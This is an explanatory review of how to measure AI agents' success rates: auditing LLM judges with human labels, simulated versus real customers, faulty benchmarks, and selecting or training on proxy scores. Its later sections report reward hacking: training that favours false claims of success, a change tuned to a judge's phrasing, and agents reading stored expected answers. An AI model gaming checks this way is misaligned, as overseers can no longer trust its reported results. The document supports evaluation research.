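One could measure error rates separately for each type of run, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 types, defined by length, kind of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs, only 21% of the target agent's runs were of a type with enough labels, and the average error was 19 points. With 4,800, that share rose to 80%, but the average error was still almost 8 points.

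Their main simulation compares four agents, with trajectories modelled partly on real data. They favoured the borrowed correction by assuming that the evaluator knew the judge's average error rates exactly. It was still off by up to 24.5 points. Only 1.6% of its 95% intervals contained the true rate, and it never recovered the correct ranking in 250 trials. Labelling a random sample of each agent's runs kept the bias below 0.3 points, and about 94% of the intervals contained the true rate. A simulation can show only that such failures are possible, but Li's results suggest they also happen with real agents.

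### Auditing a random sample

The method that succeeded in this simulation is a random audit. It combines a prediction for every run with human labels for a few. First, the evaluator predicts each run's chance of success from what they already know, such as the judge's verdict and the run's length. They then draw some runs at random for people to label. For each labelled run, they calculate how far the prediction was off, and scale this up to stand for all the similar runs that nobody labelled. In symbols,

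$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{m}(V_i) + \frac{R_i}{\varphi(V_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat{m}(V_i)\big)\right]$$

$V_i$ is what the evaluator knows about run $i$ before labelling, $\hat{m}(V_i)$ is the predicted chance of success, and $Y_i$ is the human label. $R_i$ is 1 if people label the run and 0 if they don't, and $\varphi(V_i)$ is the chance that the random draw selects the run for labelling. If that chance is 10% for every run, each labelled run's prediction error counts ten times.

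The predictions can be wrong without biasing the result. Suppose we evaluate agent B with predictions learned from agent A, where 80% of accepted runs and 20% of rejected runs truly succeeded. B has 57% of its runs accepted, so its average predicted success rate is 54%. In the audit, however, only 71% of B's accepted runs and 10% of its rejected runs turn out to have succeeded. The average correction is −9 points, which lowers the estimate to 45%. A real estimate would vary around this value because the runs to be labelled are chosen at random.

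Bad predictions make the audit's estimate less precise, and the audit must also meet three conditions. The prediction for a run can't use that run's own label. Every run needs a known, positive chance of being selected for labelling, so the evaluator can't just label whichever runs look interesting. The labels also have to be right, or the audit will estimate how often annotators pass the agent rather than how often it succeeds.

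Runs can have different chances of being selected for labeling. Labels are most useful where the outcome is hardest to predict, which for agent B means sampling accepted runs about 1.5 times as often as rejected ones. The benefit is small, though. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, sampling all runs equally gave a variance only about 8% above the lowest possible.

Evaluators also like to check results as labels come in and stop when the answer looks clear. This invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. When Ameur and colleagues simulated checking after each of 3,000 runs, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of trials. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of trials but were wider at the end. These intervals require the agent to stay the same throughout, so evaluators have to start again if the agent is updated.

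### How many labels a judge saves

If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes, combining $n$ labels with the verdicts gives at most the precision of $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels alone, however many extra runs the judge scores. For agents A and B, the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is just under 1.6. To estimate the 5-point gap between them to within 5 points, an evaluator would need to label about 760 runs per agent without a judge and about 490 with one, if the labelled tasks were drawn separately for each agent.

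Labelling both agents on the same tasks usually reduces the total, because easy and hard tasks then affect both alike. But it also leaves less for the judge to contribute. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the true gap comes from the few tasks where they differ, while the judge can make mistakes on all of them. Li shows that, for a judge with the same error rates on both versions and equally variable outcomes and errors,

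$$\tau_D - 1 = (\tau - 1)\,\frac{1-r}{1-r_\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ is how many ordinary labels one label is worth for a single success rate, and $\tau_D$ is the same figure for the difference between the versions. The correlation between the versions' outcomes is $r$, and $r_\varepsilon$ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If $\tau$ is 1.57, $r$ is 0.6 and the errors are unrelated, $\tau_D$ is only 1.23. With 80 labelled tasks, Li's judges narrowed the interval for a comparison by just 5%.

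*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for these methods, and applies it to R-Judge, a public set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts labelled the conversations by whether the agent's behaviour posed a security risk, not by whether it completed the task. The true share of risky conversations was 52.5%, but a leading language model judged 65.5% to be risky.

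Merad and colleagues repeatedly hid all but 100 of the labels and estimated the share from the remaining labels and the judge's verdicts. The intervals contained the true share about as often as they should, and the estimates were as precise as those from 143 to 157 labels without the judge. Intervals based on the judge alone were narrower but usually missed the true share. The best results came from dividing the conversations by field, such as finance or programming, and sampling more from fields where the judge's verdicts varied most. This method did slightly better than choosing conversations by the judge's stated confidence.

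The test was favourable in one respect, because the labelled and unlabelled conversations came from the same set. Merad and colleagues say that a match between the two is the assumption users most often violate, typically by reusing labels they collected earlier.

### Alarms on single runs

A correct success rate doesn't show which runs failed, so stopping a failing run early requires a rule for single runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) provides one that limits how often successful runs are flagged as failing. The rule works with any verifier that scores a run after each step.

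The method first uses labelled runs to learn how scores typically develop in successes and in failures. After step $t$ of a new run, it computes

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \dots, S_t)}$$

where $S_1, \dots, S_t$ are the scores so far, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are how likely such scores are in a failed and in a successful run. A high value suggests failure. To choose the alarm threshold, the method takes a separate set of labelled successes, finds the highest $M_t$ that each one reached, and sets the threshold so that only a small share would have exceeded it, with a margin for chance. Using each run's highest value is what makes it safe to check after every step.

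The method needs at least 29 labelled successes to set a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate to at most 10% with 95% confidence. Sadhuka and colleagues recommend a few hundred labelled runs in total. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, they allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40%. Their method flagged 78% of the failed runs and 31% of the successful ones. Applying the same cut-off directly to the verifier's scores flagged 84% of the failed runs but also 60% of the successful ones.

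The guarantee limits only how often the method wrongly stops successful runs. With an uninformative verifier, the method could keep this false alarm rate low and still miss nearly every failure. A user more concerned about missed failures can swap the roles of success and failure, so that the guarantee limits missed failures but not false alarms. New runs must also resemble the labelled ones, so a new version of the agent would need new labels.

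### What one can report without labels

Without any labeled runs, the judge's verdicts alone don't narrow down the true success rate at all, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves. The judge could have given any set of verdicts without regard to whether the runs succeeded, so the verdicts are consistent with any success rate from 0% to 100%. Adding more judges or repeating the question doesn't help, because the errors may depend on one another in any way. The three-judge method avoids this result only by assuming that the judges err independently.

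An evaluator can make progress by assuming a minimum quality for the judge. Suppose it accepts at least a share $a$ of true successes and rejects at least a share $b$ of true failures. The judged rate $p$ must then be at least $a\theta$, and the share of rejected runs, $1-p$, must be at least $b(1-\theta)$. Rearranging both gives

$$\frac{p+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{p}{a}$$

with any limit outside 0 to 1 cut off there. For pass or fail verdicts, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that no narrower range follows from these assumptions. The minimums have to come from somewhere, such as labelled runs of similar agents or tests with planted faults, and the range is only as trustworthy as they are.

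An assumption about a particular group of runs is sometimes easier to defend. If three judges unanimously accept 30% of an agent's runs, and at least 90% of those runs succeed, then the agent's success rate is at least 27%, regardless of how the judges' errors are related.

Old labels may also cover only part of an agent's runs. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the labelled runs could not be used to estimate the judge's accuracy on 20% of the target runs. Counting all of those as failures gave a success rate of 44.5%, and counting them all as successes gave 64.5%, a range that included the true rate of 52.5%. Assuming that the judge was as accurate on these runs as on short ones gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

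Ranges like these give each agent a set of possible ranks. If agent $i$'s success rate lies between $\ell_i$ and $u_i$, its best possible rank among $K$ agents is 1 plus the number of agents whose lower limit exceeds $u_i$. Its worst possible rank is $K$ minus the number of agents whose upper limit is below $\ell_i$. The next table adds an agent C to the example, under the assumption that the judge accepts at least 80% of every agent's successes and rejects at least 70% of its failures.

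| Agent | Judged rate | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 28.6% | 62.5% | 1 or 2 |
| B | 57% | 38.6% | 71.3% | 1 or 2 |
| C | 15% | 0% | 18.8% | 3 |

The assumptions are enough to place C last but not to order A and B. With a limited number of runs, the ranges would also have to allow for chance, and that calculation must account for related tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating the 400 tasks as unrelated produced at least one false ranking in 18.8% of trials, compared with 3.5% when the analysis grouped tasks by project.

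Ranking the agents by the midpoint of each range would put B ahead of A again. Ameur and colleagues tested such rankings in a simulation where the midpoints were off by 2.5 points in alternating directions. The midpoint order was never entirely correct in 1,000 trials, while the sets of possible ranks contained every agent's true rank in every trial.

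## Do scores on stand-in tasks predict performance on the real ones?

Correcting a judge's errors gives an agent's success rate on the test tasks, with the test's users and software. A company usually wants to know how often the agent will succeed with its own customers. That rate can differ even if the judge never makes a mistake, because the test tasks may be easier or harder than the real ones, and simulated customers and systems may behave differently from real ones.

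### A perfect scorer with the wrong tasks

Suppose a company tests two agents on easy and hard requests and scores every outcome without error. Easy requests make up 80% of the test but only 40% of real customers' requests.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 90% | 80% |
| Success on hard requests | 30% | 50% |
| Test score (80% easy) | 78% | 74% |
| Success on customers' requests (40% easy) | 54% | 62% |

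The test overstates A's success rate by 24 points and ranks the agents in the wrong order. Adding more requests in the same proportions would only make the company more confident in the 78% figure.

If the company knows the real mix, it can reweight the results to get the correct figure, 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%. But a test of 100 requests contains only 20 hard ones, so the margin of error grows from about ±7 points to ±12. Reweighting also can't help with requests that the test leaves out. If the test had contained only easy requests, A's success rate with customers could be anything from 36% to 96%.

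Simulation can also change the success rate within each kind of request. Suppose real customers explain themselves less clearly than simulated ones, so that A succeeds on 85% of their easy requests and 20% of their hard ones. Its real success rate is then 46%. In general, the error in a test score is

$$p - \theta^* = \Big(p - \sum_k v_k s_k\Big) + \sum_k (v_k - w_k)\,s_k + \sum_k w_k\,(s_k - r_k)$$

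where $p$ is the judged rate in the test and $\theta^*$ the success rate on the target tasks. For each kind of task $k$, $v_k$ and $w_k$ are its shares of the test and of the target tasks, and $s_k$ and $r_k$ are the agent's true success rates under simulated and real conditions. The first term is the scoring error, the second comes from the choice of tasks and the third from the simulation. For agent A they are 0, 24 and 8 points. Human labels on the test runs can correct only the first term. The terms can also cancel, so a test may give the right figure by luck.

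### A payment service made of language models

Proxy State-Based Evaluation, which Chuang and colleagues at PayPal introduced in February 2026, simulates both the customer and the software. It starts from a written scenario, such as a customer wanting to add 100 dollars to their balance. The scenario contains the customer's goal, what the customer knows, the starting facts in the system (such as the balance and a valid bank account), the expected final state (a balance 100 dollars higher) and how the agent should behave.

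One language model plays the customer. When the agent calls a tool, another model writes the tool's response, based on the system facts and the current state of the imaginary database. A third model, the state tracker, then infers what the database would now contain. It rereads the full record each time so that errors don't build up. A requested change takes effect only if the tool's response reports success, so the balance stays the same if the agent tells the customer it has added the money but never called the tool.

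At the end, a judge compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with what should happen in the scenario. It labels the result a success, a failure by the agent, or a failure caused by the simulated customer. A separate judge looks for facts that the simulated customer or tools made up.

The agreement rate of more than 90% between humans and the judges, mentioned earlier, is higher than the rate for task success alone. In a check of 50 conversations, two experts and the judge all agreed on whether the agent had completed the goal 82.7% of the time. For made-up facts, all three agreed 94.7% of the time, both for tools and for customers. These three figures average 90.7%, which may be the source of the overall rate. On goal completion, the judge's average agreement with an expert must have been between 83% and 91%, depending on how often the judge, rather than an expert, was the one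 who disagreed.

The simulators seem to make few mistakes. The simulated tools made something up in 1.33% of runs, and the simulated customer did in 0.67%. These rates come from the judge, though, and someone disagreed in about 5% of the conversations the experts checked, so rates this low are only approximate. Three people also checked 50 of the state tracker's updates and found 92% correct.

When Chuang and colleagues used the older GPT-4o as the state tracker, made-up tool responses rose to 3.61%. Deleting facts from the scenarios also made the simulators invent more, so people have to write the scenarios carefully.

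Chuang and colleagues then changed the models that run the test. The first column shows the results with OpenAI's models as the simulators and the judge.

| Agent | OpenAI simulators and judge | OpenAI simulators, Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 77.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
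| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |

The agents ranked in the same order every time, but using Gemini as the judge lowered their success rates by 5 to 12 points. The test is therefore much stronger evidence for the ranking than for any particular success rate.

The trained Qwen3-30B learned from GPT-5's successful runs on 157 scenarios, and the table reports results on 51 others. Its improvement therefore carried over to new scenarios, with the largest gain in conversations of five or more turns, where success rose from 42.8% to 69.4%. But the new scenarios were written for the same benchmark and used the same kinds of simulator and judge. A live payment service can time out, or confirm one amount and record another, and a model writing plausible responses in its place may rarely do either. Chuang and colleagues didn't compare their results with PayPal's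 live system or real customers.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 511 working tools across 16 kinds of app instead of simulated ones, and compares the stored data before and after each run. This rules out invented tool responses, but a language model still plays the user. A second judge checks that the simulated user behaved coherently, which is a lower standard than behaving like a real person.

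### Simulated customers and real people

By default, the customer in Chuang and colleagues' tests is a "power user" who states every requirement at the start, which makes them more helpful than real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulated customer. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than when people did.

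The simulated customers probably made the task easier. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short and 49% were polite, compared with about 29% and 15% of people's. Simulated customers also complained less and tended to volunteer details such as order numbers. Using a more capable model didn't reliably fix this. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5 mini's prompt to make it imitate the participants, some of its behaviors became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell.

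Some of the 14-point gap may also have arisen because some participants, who were paid to play a role, strayed from their instructions. If a participant asks for something slightly different and the agent does it, the benchmark's program still records a failure. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations recorded as failures as successful, which fits this explanation. However, they also rated a third of the conversations recorded as successes as failures or only partly successful.

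Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the choice of simulator also affects the agent's success rate. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then gave people 18 of these tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how many of five simulated attempts succeeded, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages were close because larger errors at different difficulty levels partly cancelled. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five.

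Part of the result on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance, because an agent that completes a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the shortfall on the moderately hard tasks, though there were only three tasks per level.

The agent also did worse with some groups. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 or older, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. One simulated customer can't represent both groups of speakers, so an evaluation can have the wrong mix of users as well as the wrong mix of tasks.

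Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Evaluators can report whether the ranking stays the same.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Developers often choose between versions of an agent by having simulated customers talk to each one and releasing the version a judge scores higher. *GAUGE*, from September 2026, tests this practice on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks. It covers about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents (13 models at various settings). Each simulated customer has one of six personalities, such as impatient, distracted or anxious.

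The researchers compared three scores with the benchmark's own success check. One model judged the whole record, giving priority to the company's policy and to whether the agent had solved the problem. A second model read only the dialogue and rated how the conversation had felt from an ordinary shopper's point of view. Three people rated 150 conversations in the same way.

| Score | Failure rate, all conversations | Failure rate, highly rated conversations | AUROC |
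|---|---|---|---|
| People's satisfaction | 57.3% | 57.5% | 0.44 |
| Simulated satisfaction | 40.2% | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Judge with the whole record | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0.73 |

Conversations that left people satisfied failed about as often as conversations in general. The customer described earlier, whose T-shirt order the agent never changed, was among the satisfied ones. The problem also appeared in a maths lesson, where a student had to work out how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutoring agent answered 165, although its own working implied 330, and the student rated the lesson 10 out of 10.

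The first row is based on only 40 satisfied conversations. The annotators also couldn't see the agent's tool calls and were told to rate how it felt to be served, so the result isn't evidence that people can't recognise failure when they look for it. Satisfaction was a poor proxy for success here, though it is worth measuring for its own sake.

The judge that read everything ranked the 25 agents well, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but it was much less reliable for agents of similar quality, which are the ones developers usually have to choose between. When two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the judge ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs (95% confidence interval 12% to 50%), compared with 0.9% of the other pairs. Averaging four judges gave the same 31%, because they mostly got the same pairs wrong.

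Changing the model that played the customers hardly affected the ranking, but it changed the success rates. In a test of 12 versions of one agent, four of them deliberately handicapped, the average success rate on the same retail tasks was 32% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and 21% with GPT-5.4. Replacing the benchmark's default customer with the six personalities also lowered the average, from 47% to 27%. An evaluator who reports a success rate from simulation should therefore state which model played the customers and what personalities they had.

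### When the benchmark is wrong

Most of these comparisons assume that a benchmark's own checking program is right, which can be risky. WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, had ambiguous instructions and faulty checks. *WebArena Verified* audited every task and fixed these problems. Where the old program searched an answer for particular text, the new one recognises equivalent ways of writing the same value. For tasks that should change something on a site, it checks the site's stored data. On one agent, the repairs reduced false negatives by about 11%.

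Benchmark errors can limit the scores agents can reach. *WebChoreArena* (2025) considered 684 WebArena tasks and reviewed 229 that three different agents had all failed. About 134 had a wrong answer, an ambiguous instruction or a faulty check. That is a fifth of the 684 tasks, so even a flawless agent might have scored only about 80%. The review left out tasks that any of the agents had passed, so it couldn't find most errors that let bad runs pass.

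Running the benchmark correctly is also difficult. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that changes left behind by one WebArena task can affect the result of another, and its developers corrected the labels of 71 tasks themselves. *Web$hell* (2026) used the repaired version of the benchmark in October 2026 but left out 23 of the 812 tasks because the researchers couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia that those tasks need.

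Other benchmarks have similar faults. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases the scoring program had rejected a good result, and in 7 the task was impossible. One task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on WebArena, so the same correction won't work for every benchmark. Dong and colleagues looked only at runs scored as failures, so they can't estimate how often the scoring programs pass bad runs.

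Tasks in benchmarks that use live websites also change over time. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited WebVoyager's 643 tasks on 15 sites. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as one to "book" a hotel when the agent was only supposed to find one. More than 75 tasks contained dates that have since passed. A site may also show different pages in different countries, or block the agent with a CAPTCHA. Some evaluators count a CAPTCHA block as a failure, while others don't report how they handled it.

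Developers dealt with these problems in their own ways, so their published scores aren't comparable.

| Agent | Tasks used | How success was judged | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur | 643 | Automatically, from one screenshot | 53% |
| Agent-E | 643 | By one person per task | 73.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatically | 85.8% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | By three people per task | 83.5% |
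| Browser Use | 588 | Automatically, with failures rechecked by people | 89% |

Browser Use's developers rechecked runs that the automatic judge had failed or couldn't decide on, but not those it had passed, so the rechecking could only raise the score. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by changing the required rating for a cookie recipe from five stars to at least 4.5.

Akkil and colleagues wrote a new version of the benchmark with 535 tasks. It names the website for each task, sets dates relative to the day of the test and allows retries only for outside problems such as CAPTCHAs. Annotators agreed on 95.9% of outcomes. OpenAI's agent Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks, below the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

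About 15% of the original tasks needed little more than general knowledge or a simple search, and Akkil and colleagues removed tasks of this kind and added harder ones. They also fail an agent that finds the answer on a different website, which many users wouldn't mind. The 18-point difference therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's figure was 18 points too high. Which score is more relevant depends on how someone plans to use the agent.

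### Comparisons with live results

Very few published studies compare an agent's scores on simulated tasks with its results in real use. *GAUGE*, for example, includes no tests with live customers. Two companies have published partial comparisons.

The Brazilian bank Nubank uses an agent to handle questions about card deliveries. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the agent that the bank had deployed. A language model judged all the conversations on the same five criteria. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the other two, and their correlation with the real scores was 0.74.

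The simulation's ranking of the four versions is encouraging but weak evidence, since one in six random orderings would do at least as well. The simulation was less accurate about the level of performance, with a failure score for the worst version of 0.56, compared with 0.44 with real customers. Simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. Only 22% used 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. A simpler simulator did worse and ranked the best version last. Because the same judge scored both sets of conversations, the study tests the simulated customers and tools but can't reveal errors the judge makes on both.

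Nubank also used simulation to choose versions for live trials. In simulation, an agent with a new underlying model failed to retrieve status information far more often than one with the old model (35.2% against 2.4%), and the developers changed its prompt to reduce these failures before trying it with customers. In the live trial, the new agent raised the share of cases that customers completed without asking for a person by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. This seems a good use of a simulator, but Alcobaça and colleagues report no live trials of versions that the simulation had rejected, so we don't know how many of those would have done well. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator.

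The other company is Meituan, which uses an agent for customer service in food delivery. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested six successive versions in simulation and with real customers. From the first version to the last, simulated accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, but customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below that of the existing agent, built on GPT-5.4, to 1.7 points above it. The existing agent still scored higher than the last version in simulation.

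The simulation may have been too easy to show the improvement. It also ignores wording and politeness, which probably matter to customers. Satisfaction isn't the same as success, as *GAUGE* shows, so we can't tell from the live figures whether the simulated accuracy was right. To find out, Jiang and colleagues would need to know how many real customers' problems each version solved.

Researchers in related fields have more live results. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) checks simulated users of recommendation systems against 55 past live trials, giving each simulated user only information from before the trial. *A/B Agent* (2026) compares a language model's scores for proposed business strategies with what happened when companies tried them, and finds a correlation of 0.67 for the overall score. Neither study scores agent runs, but a company with records of its agent's past versions could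 test its simulator the same way.

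## What happens when agents are selected or trained on the proxy?

A judge can be good enough to estimate an agent's success rate but still be a poor guide for choosing runs or training the agent. Selection and training both favour runs with high scores, whether or not the agent succeeded, so failures that the judge wrongly accepts become more common among the runs a developer keeps.

### More attempts can't beat the judge's precision

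Suppose an agent attempts a task until the judge accepts a run, and then submits that run. On each attempt, the chance of a success that the judge accepts is $\theta q_1$, and the chance of a failure that it accepts is $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$. The submitted run is therefore a real success with probability

$$\frac{\theta q_1}{\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)}$$

This is the precision of the accepted runs. It doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so more attempts can't raise the success rate above this ceiling. Let $s$ be the chance that the judge accepts a given attempt (the denominator above). If the agent may make at most $N$ attempts, its success rate is the ceiling times $1-(1-s)^N$, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of them (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). The next table assumes a sensitivity of 0.80.

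| True success per attempt | False positive rate | Success with 1 attempt | With 5 | With 20 | Ceiling | At least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 16% | 43% | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 4% | 13% | 17% | 17% | 64% |
| 20% | 0.01 | 16% | 57% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

In the first row, 20 attempts almost always include a success, but the agent submits one only half the time.

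The calculation assumes that attempts at a task are independent, and that the chance of success and the judge's error rates are the same on every attempt. These rates usually differ between tasks, which lowers the average ceiling. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time on half the tasks and 5% on the other half, the ceilings are 68% and 17%. The average success rate is still 20%, but the average ceiling is 43%.

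Asking the judge several times about each run can lower the ceiling further. Suppose the judge accepts each success 80% of the time, independently on every call. Of the failures, 30% are convincing, and the judge accepts these 60% of the time but always rejects the rest. At a true success rate of 20%, the ceiling is 53% with one call per run. With a majority vote over many calls, the judge accepts every success but also every convincing failure, so the ceiling falls to 45%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on the maths problems in MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on the science questions in GPQA.

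Many systems submit the highest-scoring run instead of any accepted run. With enough attempts, their success rate approaches the precision of the very highest-scoring runs. That precision is above the ordinary ceiling if top scores mostly go to real successes, and below it if they mostly go to convincing failures.

### An acceptance after many rejections

The number of attempts before an acceptance is also evidence of how hard the task is. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time on half of its tasks and 2% of the time on the others, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. A run that the judge accepts on the first attempt has a 58% chance of being a success. If the judge rejects five attempts and accepts the sixth, the chance is only 22%, because the task is probably one of the hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds this pattern in maths problems when human experts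 check the accepted answers, and also finds that language model judges underestimate how many of those answers are wrong.

Extra attempts can do harm when wrong results carry a penalty. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write up to 200 solutions to each programming problem and submit the first one that passed the benchmark's tests, then used a larger set of tests to determine whether it was correct. A correct solution earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points. Even if computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and it could be zero for weak models when the penalty was high.

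They also found that some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they made, because too many of their passing solutions were wrong. Iyengar reports that a wrong solution is more likely to pass if it comes from a stronger model. Both findings can be true because weak models write so many more wrong solutions.

### Selecting a version of the agent

Developers also test many versions of an agent and keep the one with the highest score. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 100 runs, the highest score will average about 59% by luck alone, even with a perfect judge.

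If the judge is imperfect, some versions may also win by suiting the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated improvement loop that produced a meaningless change, which scored very well because it matched the judge's phrasing. In early tests, agents with access to files also found stored results from previous evaluations and read the expected answers.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that good average accuracy doesn't prevent such errors. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of approving each of 100 useless changes, it would have an 87% chance of approving at least one. Repeated votes reduce this risk only if the judge's verdict on the same change varies.

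### Random errors and exploitable errors

If the judge rejects some successes during reinforcement learning, training slows, but the agent can still learn from the rest. If the judge accepts failures, the agent learns to repeat them.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested this difference with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given point. They randomly changed some positive rewards to negative, or some negative rewards to positive. The arm still learned when it lost a very large share of its positive rewards, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose. This may be partly because most positions aren't the goal, so a given false positive rate creates many more wrong rewards than the same false negative rate.

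A more recent theory treats the two kinds of error almost equally. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt's reward depends on how far it scores above or below the group's average. A success scores $q_1$ on average and a failure $1-q_0$, so the difference between them is Youden's J. If $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, it changes during training at the rate

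$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, failures die out, and noise only makes this slower. When J is negative, failures take over. The researchers confirmed the change of direction at zero by training a small model to write Python programs while randomly flipping some of the verdicts.

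This is reassuring only if the judge is equally likely to accept every kind of failure. Suppose it accepts 80% of successes. Before training, one failure in ten is a false claim of success, which the judge always accepts, and it always rejects other failures. The false positive rate is then 10% and J is 0.70. But a false claim gets an average reward of 1.0 and a real success only 0.8, so training favours false claims. As they replace other failures, the false positive rate approaches 100% and J falls towards −0.20, even though it was high before training.

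False positives don't always spread this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tests with naturally occurring gaps, and the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow. But close to half of the reward that leaked through these gaps went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that analyzing the tests could have identified beforehand.

### Over-optimisation

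Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens when a proxy is optimized too far, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used these proxies to pick the best of $n$ responses or to train a language model. With more optimization, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

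They measured how far each method had moved the model's behaviour from its starting point by a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original probabilities. The gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The distance grows slowly with $n$, from about 2.4 for 1,000 responses to 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

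Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early.

The fall in the gold score must come from some error in the proxy other than simple noise. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, only more slowly. The proxy might instead reward features that usually accompany good responses but that the model can produce without making the response better.

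These experiments used GPT-3 models and text responses, and treated one model's output as the ground truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Agents trained on judges' verdicts

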